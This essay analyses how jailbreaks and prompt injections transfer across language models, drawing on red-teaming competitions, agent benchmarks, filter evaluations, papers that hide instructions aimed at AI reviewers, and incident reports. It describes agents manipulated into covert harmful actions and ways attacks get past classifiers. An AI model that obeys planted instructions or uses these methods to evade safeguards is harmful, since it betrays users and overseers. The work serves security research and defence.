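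Across three families of injected sentences, average success fell from 60.7% on the released model to 36.8% on the fine-tuned one, whose training data happened to include 109 examples of injections. After the researchers added 761 more, the average dropped to 3.6%, even though the test used different wording from the training.

Averages like this can understate the risk. Against another version of Laya, trained on four families of attack, the average string worked 5% of the time, but at least one of 34 strings worked on 58% of items. An attacker would need feedback from the target to find that string. Laya is also very different from a chatbot, since it has 421 million parameters and writes no text. All the test data were synthetic.

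If these results carry over to chatbots, fine-tuning on attack-like examples would remove much of the weakness a chatbot inherits from the open model, while fine-tuning only on plain refusals would leave most of it in place. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training on the same fine-tuned models with the same transferred suffixes.

### Hiding the ancestor

Tan and colleagues propose a defence that needs no examples of attacks. Before fine-tuning, the company uses a secret key to rearrange the downloaded model's parameters without changing its outputs. Across the eight families, this cut the specialised attack's average success rate from 63–89% to 16–34%. An attacker can guess keys and fine-tune a stand-in for each one, which takes about 12 GPU-hours per guess. The best of ten guesses had an average success rate of 29.9% across three families.

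Performance changed little. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy in school maths rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, which is within normal variation. The share of answers containing valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other.

It isn't obvious why the defence works. As in the proof by Gupta and colleagues, the same text jailbreaks must work on the original and the rearranged model before fine-tuning. Part of the rearrangement only changes the order of the network's internal units. Standard training applies the same rule to every unit, so reordering them first should produce the same fine-tuned model in a different order. The other part rescales numbers in the attention layers, which can change what the model learns. The protection may therefore come mainly from changing the course of fine-tuning rather than from hiding anything. Testing the reordering and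 the rescaling separately would help settle this.

### How many products share an ancestor

An inherited weakness is worth more to an attacker if many products share it. Data from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, give some idea of how common derived models are. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found sprawling family trees of very different sizes. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. The child models include merged and compressed versions as well as fine-tuned ones. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

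None of these figures measures the number of commercial products. A download may be a hobbyist's experiment or an automated test, and a company doesn't have to upload its model or name the open model it started from. We therefore don't know how many products depend on any one open model, but the number could be large for the most popular ones, given how many uploaded models derive from them.

The attacker also has to know which ancestor to use. Some companies announce it, and Tan and colleagues give the programming services Replit and Phind as examples. They also cite research that identified a model's ancestor from its answers with over 90% accuracy. This method requires querying the target, so the attacker gives up some of the secrecy of offline development. But queries can also improve the attack. When the researchers let their specialised attack learn from the target's answers, its success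 rate on the five Llama 2 7B descendants rose from 66–78% to 75–85%.

A real product would differ from the test models in other ways. The main experiments used small models, most of them already old in 2025, and fine-tuned them with a single pass through a public dataset. The specialised attack reached 52% to 64% on descendants of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only with LoRA. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between true and unrelated ancestors on the leading open models of 2026.

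The test models also had no outer filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Du and colleagues ran five automated attacks directly against three open models, and the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average without a defence. The average fell to about 25% with Llama Guard checking the prompts or the answers, and to 1% or less with either of two newer filters. The attackers in those tests weren't trying to get past a filter, so one who tried to would probably do better.

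## Red-teaming competitions and agent benchmarks

In a red-teaming competition, people try to make AI models misbehave, usually for prize money, and the organisers record every attempt. This produces many attacks in ordinary language, many of them against commercial models that an attacker can't run privately. The organisers can then try the successful attacks on other models.

The most detailed transfer test of this kind comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models were the hardest to break, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking because the website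 gave each model a random name.

Each scenario began with an agent partway through a task, such as sorting email or fixing code. The participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, and used it to try to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user in its final answer. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually judged the answer.

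The participants had a much easier job than a real attacker. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off any separate filters around their models.

Even so, most attempts failed, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requirement to hide the attack lowered these rates considerably. Opus took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts, but met the other conditions, such as hiding it, in only about a quarter of those cases.

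### Re-running the successful attacks

For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on the 13 models from the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four of the 15 models can't process images, so they received only 2,449 of the attacks. The transfer rate here is the share of a source model's sampled attacks that succeeded on a target model.

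| Source model | Attacks sampled | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (re-run) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken robust models worked on many models, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, almost never worked on Claude. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with suffixes, but that could have been just because one target was easier to break. In the Arena data, attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 44% of the time, and attacks that had broken Qwen succeeded on it 1% of the time. Because the target was the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference.

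Re-running attacks on the same model shows how much of the loss is due to luck. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again, and the rates for Qwen3 VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar. Attacks from Opus did about as well on other models as they did when re-run on Opus. Attacks from Qwen still worked on Qwen much of the time, but nearly all failed against Claude, a drop far too large to be due to luck.

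Across all 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 53% on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus. Each rate includes attacks that had already broken that model. At least 22 of the about 67 successes against Opus came from the 44 attacks that had already broken it. Without those 44, the Opus rate would be 1.7% or lower.

Each re-run also kept the scenario, the conversation and the tools the same. *INFUSE* (2026) instead kept the model the same and replayed successful injections against coding agents in a different agent program. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked. An attacker who doesn't know what software surrounds the target should probably expect a lower success rate than the Arena's figures.

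### What an observed 0% rules out

None of the 276 sampled attacks from Qwen3 VL is reported to have worked on Opus. If each had the same independent chance *q* of working, the probability of seeing no successes would be

(1 − *q*)^276

This probability falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 1.1%, so the result is hard to reconcile with a higher true rate. If the reported 0% was rounded down from one success, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

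The attacks weren't really independent, though. With at most nine from each scenario, the 276 attacks must cover at least 31 scenarios. If all the attacks on a scenario succeeded or failed together, there could be as few as 31 independent observations, and the limit could be as high as about 9%. The true limit is presumably between the two figures, and probably much nearer the lower one.

It also helps to compare these attacks with an average attempt in the competition. Participants broke Opus in 0.5% of attempts, and 276 independent attempts at that rate would produce no successes about a quarter of the time. On Sonnet 4.5, attacks from Qwen succeeded 1% of the time, which was also the average rate for attempts on Sonnet. Having worked on Qwen thus gave an attack no visible advantage against either Claude model. (The average attempt had an advantage of its own, because participants could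 adapt their text to the model they were attacking.)

A low success rate for unmodified attacks doesn't mean that a model is safe from modified ones. *Heads of Security* (2026) makes this point about its own transfer results, which came from attackers trained against a small open-weight model.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on another Gray Swan benchmark broke Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been 99%, so some test cases must be much harder than others.

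The organisers published 95 of the attacks on Qwen because none had worked on any closed model, which made them relatively safe to release. At least a third of the sampled Qwen attacks therefore failed on every closed model, including those that were easy to attack.

### Attacks that reached many models

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, meaning groups of successful attacks with nearly the same wording that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five. The largest contained 63 attacks and covered 9 models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. The other four each covered 5 to 9 models and 3 to 8 scenarios.

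These figures show how widely the attacks worked, but not how reliably. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and 63 successes can cover at most a third of them. The researchers also searched only successful attacks, so the figures don't show how often similar wording failed.

The groups show that models from different companies share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of flaws in how models learn to follow instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, is more cautious. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says only that the attacks "potentially" exploit shared weaknesses of this kind.

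These groups' reach also depended on very few people. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. A participant who found wording that worked would naturally try it in as many places as possible.

### Why do attacks on robust models transfer further?

According to Dziemian and colleagues, an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following", which other models share, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. This is plausible, but the same pattern could arise even if the attacks all exploited the same kind of weakness.

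Selection could explain why attacks transfer more often from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. Suppose 1,000 attacks have the same ranking from strongest to weakest on every model. The strongest 10 work on a robust model, and the strongest 300 work on a weak one. All 10 attacks from the robust model then work on the weak one, but only 10 of the 300 attacks from the weak model (about 3%) work on the robust one. Both models could have the same flaw, with the robust one resisting it better.

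Participants could also switch between models freely, so some may have broken an easy model first and then reused the attack on Opus. The attacks that broke Opus would then include many that already worked elsewhere, which would inflate the measured transfer from Opus. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They removed duplicate attacks only within the same combination of model and scenario, so the same text could appear among the successful attacks on several models.

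Reuse can't easily explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody attacked that model during the competition, yet attacks that had broken Opus seem to have worked on it at least 44% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for the whole sample. Reuse may still have contributed, because participants attacked the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a text that already works on a dozen models has a good chance of working on one more. The dates of the attempts would show how often an attack broke a weak model before it broke Opus, but the paper doesn't report this.

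The sample from Opus is also only 44 attacks, so the measured rate of 44% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. Each re-run used the attack's original scenario, so if those 13 scenarios are easier for every model, attacks from Opus will look stronger than they are.

Attacks from Qwen have the opposite problem, since many come from scenarios where nobody broke Opus. If the 276 attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, about 97 would fall in the 13 where Opus is known to be breakable. Even with no successes in 97 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The fairest test would compare attacks from different source models within the same scenario.

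*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) goes further than the paper and suggests that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". That seems too strong. Attacks that worked on Opus succeeded against the other 14 models at rates of 44% to 81%, so a single attack would usually fail on several of them on the first try, although an attacker with a few dozen could probably break them all.

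### The same injections on every model

A benchmark can rule out reuse by giving every model the same fixed list of attacks. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with web agents in *It's a TRAP!*. They copied six popular sites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and planted messages that urged the agent to click a button or link to an attacker's site. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 messages to make 630 injections. They ran each injection once on each of six models and counted it as successful if the agent clicked.

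Like Angell and colleagues, they measure transfer only among attacks that worked on the source model. The table gives the average transfer rate from each model to the other five. Some of the counts and averages are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Source model | Successful injections out of 630 | Average transfer rate | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 89% |
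| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 67% |

The average transfer rate from a model falls steadily as the number of successful injections against it rises. Much of this decline is arithmetic, because the injections that work on both models in a pair make up a larger share of the smaller total. For example, about 71 injections worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 89% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

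A high transfer rate needn't come from strong safety training. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second as a source of transferable attacks, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have avoided many injections because it was bad at using websites.

However, the overlap between models is larger than chance would produce. If success on GPT-5 and success on DeepSeek were unrelated, about 35 injections would have worked on both (80 × 273 / 630), which is half the actual number. An injection that works on GPT-5 is about twice as likely as an average one to work on DeepSeek (89% against 43%), and one that works on DeepSeek is about twice as likely as average to work on GPT-5 (26% against 13%). In relative terms, testing on DeepSeek, the weaker model, is as informative as testing on GPT-5.

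Some of the models' shared weaknesses may have little to do with the wording of the attack. Injections that used buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek. If about half of all the injections used buttons, a shared weakness to buttons would alone raise the number expected to succeed on both models from 35 to about 48. On the LinkedIn copy, a message in a profile's "About" section succeeded more than half the time, while one in a random post almost never did. An attacker who tests on one model may mostly be learning where to put the message.

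Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The results support this, but an attacker who kept only the injections that work on GPT-5 would discard 550 of the 630, including about 200 that work on DeepSeek.

Automated jailbreaks show a similar asymmetry, and here too there were no participants to reuse attacks. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter one, on the looser of two measures, and those from a 20-billion-parameter model succeeded 82% of the time. Transfer to a 120-billion-parameter model was much weaker. The attacks also worked well on some closed commercial models, so closed models may be vulnerable even when the hardest open-weight target resists.

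### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers in the hope that an AI reviewer will give them a better score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested this on 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote the hidden text for up to three rounds, using one reviewer's scores as feedback. The researchers then tried the result on other reviewers. These are the average scores out of 10:

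| Reviewer | No hidden text | Text tuned on GPT-5 | Text tuned on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text tuned on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 7.96 | 6.77 | 5.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 9.12 | 10.00 | 8.82 |
| DeepSeek | 7.06 | 9.78 | 9.84 | 10.00 |

GPT-5 was the hardest reviewer to influence. Text tuned on GPT-5 raised the other two reviewers' scores by more than two points, while text tuned on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's score by only 0.15. A program tuned the text against one reviewer at a time, so participants can't have caused this asymmetry by moving attacks between models.

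The choice of source model mattered a lot for GPT-5 but much less for the easier reviewers. Text tuned on Gemini scored slightly higher on DeepSeek than text tuned on GPT-5, but both scores were so close to 10 that there was little room for a difference. Tuning on a hard model therefore seems to help most when the target is also hard.

DeepSeek may have been a poor source because it was too easy to fool. The starting text already earned an average score of 9.90, so the tuning stopped after about one round and the attacking program had almost nothing to learn from. The same starting text had raised GPT-5's score by 0.20 in the main experiment, so tuning it on DeepSeek gained nothing against GPT-5.

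Unless the researchers specified otherwise, the same model acted as the reviewer and wrote the hidden text, so GPT-5's text may have transferred well partly because GPT-5 is good at writing persuasive instructions. Having one model write all the attacks would separate the effect of writing skill from that of the reviewer model.

Zhou and colleagues think DeepSeek's text failed on GPT-5 because it was mostly blunt commands, which GPT-5 seems to have learned to resist. This explanation is close to the one Dziemian and colleagues give for the Arena. It is also compatible with selection, since a model that resists blunt commands will let through only other types of attack.

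The asymmetry is hard to attribute to reuse alone, because it also appears where nobody could reuse an attack. Attack strength is evidently somewhat consistent across models, but it is much less clear whether a common flaw in instruction following is the reason. Easier scenarios, more visible buttons and better-written text could all contribute to the same pattern.

### Earlier and later competitions

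Gray Swan ran an earlier, larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. It drew 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, across 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours (Gray Swan, 2025). The overall success rate was 3.4%, close to the Arena's 3.2%, and rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%. Gray Swan noted that an attack designed for one model often worked on others.

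Andy Zou, who also led the 2023 suffix experiment, said in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the competition, that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. His range falls in the middle of the Arena's much wider one, but a single range for many pairs of models doesn't show whether attacks transferred more often in one direction than the other.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further Arena rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan opened a new round in October with $300,000 in prizes. Models on the public platform now have their guardrails in place, which should make the results more relevant to real products but harder to compare with the first round. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published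 a transfer matrix for any of the later rounds.

That leaves a large gap, because the models have changed a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as already saturated by its latest models. Some open-weight models have improved just as dramatically. Reflection ran two sets of prewritten injections against them and other models:

| Open-weight model | Attack success rate, first set | Attack success rate, second set |
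|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |

Near-zero attack success rates on prewritten injections mean that an open-weight model is no longer necessarily a weak one, though they don't show that these models would resist attackers who keep adapting. In the first Arena, the open-weight models were among the easier to break, and attacks from Qwen3 VL rarely worked on the most robust commercial models. If attacks that break a robust open-weight model transfer as widely as those that broke Opus, developing attacks offline could become more useful. A transfer test that includes these newer models would help show whether they do.

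## Evidence from deployed systems

The organisers of the first Arena asked companies to turn off any separate filters around their models. In a finished product, those filters are usually on, and the company often adds hidden instructions. It can also change any of these parts without telling anyone. An attack developed on a bare model has to work despite these additions and changes.

### Getting past a filter as well as a model

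A filter is usually a classifier, often a small language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It doesn't answer requests, so it has no refusal for an attacker to suppress. A suffix that stops a chatbot from refusing might not change the classifier's label, because the text is still a request for a weapon followed by gibberish. A filter on the chatbot's answers is a bigger obstacle because the attacker needs a harmful answer to get past it, though they can try to disguise that answer.

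If a jailbreak works on the model without filters half the time, and 5% of those successful attempts get past the filters, it works on the product 2.5% of the time.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured both parts. They ran a range of published attacks on 417 harmful requests, recorded how often each attack worked without a filter, and then checked how often several filters missed it at both the input and the output. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model:

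| Type of attack | Success without a filter | Missed by OpenAI's moderation filter | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts evolved by a program | 98% | 37% | 13% | 57% |
| Prompts revised by another language model | 94% | 18% | 9% | 53% |
| Requests disguised as coding tasks | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |

The last three columns count every attempt, including those that failed on the model. An attack's success rate against the whole system therefore can't exceed its success rate on the model or the filter's miss rate, whichever is lower. Llama Guard, for example, cuts the second attack's success rate from 94% to at most 9%. But OpenAI's filter might have stopped hardly any of the successful coding attacks, since it missed more coding attempts than succeeded on the model. InjecGuard caught all the coding attempts but missed more than half of the other two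 types, so an attack that gets past one company's filter may well fail against another's.

Filters look weaker in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025). The second attack in the table still succeeded more than half the time on a Llama model behind either of two classifiers, one of which also made the system refuse many more harmless requests. This attack revises its prompt after each answer, so it may do much better when it can test revisions on the filtered system. The papers also used different models and judges.

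Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because they think jailbreaks transfer through representations that many models share. That seems sensible, although a classifier built from a language model could share some of those representations.

The best evidence on a commercial filter comes from the company that runs it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks, most of which experienced red-teamers had developed against deployed safeguards. They applied the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models and passed each exchange to the latest version of Anthropic's classifier. Most of the jailbreaks got past it close to 0% of the time.

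A few did far better. One injection escaped the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models. Some complicated ciphers escaped between 52% and 92% of the time, but the models then lost about a third of their accuracy on biology tests. An automated attack that its developers had designed to evade classifiers, and which Zhu and colleagues optimised against this one, escaped 92% to 100% of the time and cost less than 5% of accuracy. (These aren't attack success rates, because an exchange in which Claude itself refused would presumably also get past the classifier.)

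The strings for that last attack came from a single optimisation run and worked on exchanges with all three models, as expected, since the same classifier judged every exchange. For filtered products, whether two models share a filter may matter more than whether they share an ancestor. The experiment covered only Anthropic's classifier, so it doesn't show how well the strings would work against another company's.

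Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks do less damage to the abilities of stronger models. Averaged over the 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode more of the ciphers. An attacker who tests ciphers on a small open model could therefore discard some that would have worked on a larger commercial one.

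### The same 1,500 attacks on four commercial systems

The closest thing to a transfer test on deployed systems is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The researchers combined jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran all 1,500 attacks on four systems through the companies' own services, so any safeguards the companies apply there were in place.

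An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, each attack was first tried on eight requests per area, then on 24, and was dropped from any area where it failed on more than half.

| System | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
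|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's counts of universal attacks on Grok and Gemini add up to 616, but there were only 500 attacks, so at least 116 must have been universal on both systems, though perhaps in different areas. A fixed attack can therefore break deployed systems from two companies, and this isn't rare when both are weak. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the two share a particular flaw, because with counts this high, about 178 attacks would be universal on both even if success on one were unrelated to success on the other.

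None of the 385 attacks that were universal on Grok were universal on Claude or GPT. The Arena showed a similar asymmetry, with attacks that broke weak models rarely breaking strong ones, but here the models had commercial safeguards in place. Some of the attacks may still have worked on individual requests to Claude and GPT. An attack that worked on three of the first eight requests would not count as universal, but it might be enough for someone who wants help with only one thing.

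None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so hundreds of thousands of them could be universal attacks. The researchers' automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human readers identified, so the counts for the weaker systems are also somewhat low.

The researchers couldn't switch off the companies' filters, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the filters and how much from the models' own training. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have each spent more than a year improving several layers of defence. They also didn't test the consumer apps, where a company's hidden instructions can make a model easier or harder to break.

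Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying public prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. In their view, the underlying mechanism transfers. An attacker may therefore gain little by pasting last year's prompt into a new product, but still save a lot of work by reusing the idea behind it.

### Every system broke, but not to one attack

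The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards with most of the leading AI companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the Institute's Xander Davies said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He was referring to universal jailbreaks, which a user can rely on throughout the many exchanges a serious harmful project needs.

His measure of difficulty was how long the team took, which he called a rough one:

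| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies attributed most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He saw much less progress on open-weight models, since anyone who can change a model's parameters can remove its guardrails. That makes the model easy to misuse, but whether a prompt developed on it works on other models is a separate question.

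"We broke every model" means that at least one attack worked on each model, possibly a different attack each time. It does not show that any single attack worked on all of them, which is a much stronger claim.

Davies's figures suggest that the team didn't have an attack that worked on both models. They broke the older model in 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew about. If that attack had also worked on the newer model, they probably wouldn't have needed seven hours to break it. Some of what they learned on earlier models presumably made the later work faster, but Davies gives no figures for reuse.

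The news report *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) says that Cisco researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation towards biological weapons. In this kind of attack, the attacker can adapt each message to the model's last reply. The same strategy worked on all three products, but that isn't evidence that the same text would.

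### Public claims about frontier models

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, discussed transfer on a podcast in September 2026. The published description of the episode, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models "that transferred straight to frontier systems". It names no models and gives no dates or success rates. The description may refer to the 2023 suffix experiment, which fits it well and which Fredrikson helped conduct, so it shouldn't count as new evidence that such attacks transfer to the frontier models of 2026.

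Other claims are specific but disputed. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted examples and said he had bypassed its safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak. They may disagree partly about which requests count. Davies explained that a model's safeguards can hold for hours against biological misuse but fail within minutes on other harmful requests. A screenshot of a bad answer and a company's report of strong safeguards can therefore both be accurate. Pliny's claim also concerned only one company's model.

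Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. 0DIN, a group that catalogues jailbreaks, instead blamed Pliny's post.

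The government's reasons are harder to establish because it hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it, so the public account comes mainly from Anthropic and the press. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read the Amazon findings, denied that they described a jailbreak. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying that the researchers had used the kind of prompts that defenders need.

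The episode involved several models but is not evidence of transfer. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. It cited this as evidence that the technique had not unlocked any special capability. If those models would have done the work without being tricked, the technique did not break their safeguards.

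### How long an attack keeps working

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report and announced it on June 30, 18 days after the order. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more coding requests that are harmless. A separate classifier helps because a company can replace it without retraining the model.

The attack was useful for less than eighteen days, because the public had had access to Fable for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and nobody could use the attack while the model was offline. Eighteen days is probably not a typical time to a fix either, since few jailbreak reports involve a government order. The 99% figure applies to one specific technique, so a reworded version might succeed more often.

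0DIN's catalogue gives some idea of how many attacks still work when a company releases a new model. It lists 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If all 91 were among the original 130, 70% of the attacks survived the first upgrade. 0DIN treats the Fable 5 figure as a minimum because the suspension cut testing short.

A new version of a model doesn't always fix the old one's vulnerabilities. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that the ten attacks that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 were no longer universal on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more.

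Some old attacks still work on the newest models, though rarely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each new release with attacks from its public competitions. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rate on Gemini was 6.2%.

How long an attack lasts also depends on whether anyone reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. This matters more for an attack that transfers, because a fix by one company leaves the others exposed until somebody tells them too. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted copy of their report before publication.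 Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The draft scale rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. It doesn't include how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. I think it should, because each affected product needs its own fix.

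No single company is in a good position to find out how often real attackers reuse one prompt on several services. Each can search its own logs for repeated prompts, but can't see what the same person sent to a competitor. A company's monitoring is also most likely to have missed the most successful jailbreaks, and an attacker who developed a prompt on a private model may have left no failed attempts in the logs. A company that does spot reuse may not report it, to avoid advertising the prompt. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that reuse is rare. Companies could learn more by comparing fingerprints of the prompts they flag, although simple fingerprints would miss reworded versions.

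## What transfer rates imply for the attacker's payoff

An attack that works on several systems can earn back its development cost several times over. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the economics of ordinary cyberattacks with a toy model:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

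Developing an attack costs the same however many victims it has, so attackers who want money prefer software with many users. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to build than one on a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper.

To add transfer, let *t*ᵢ be the chance that an attack works on target *i*, *v*ᵢ the value of a success there, *q*ᵢ the cost of trying, and *C* the development cost. Then

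expected profit = Σ(*t*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) − *C*

The sum covers only the targets worth trying, those where *t*ᵢ*v*ᵢ exceeds *q*ᵢ. An attacker who tests prompts privately and discards the failures should use the transfer rate among the prompts that passed.

If trials are cheap, an attacker can profit even with a low success rate. In one demonstration by Carlini and colleagues, a language model operated a bank's website to transfer $500, using about $3 of computing. At those prices, an attack would cover its computing costs if it worked on more than 0.6% of victims. But each trial also risks detection, which can matter much more than the cost of computing.

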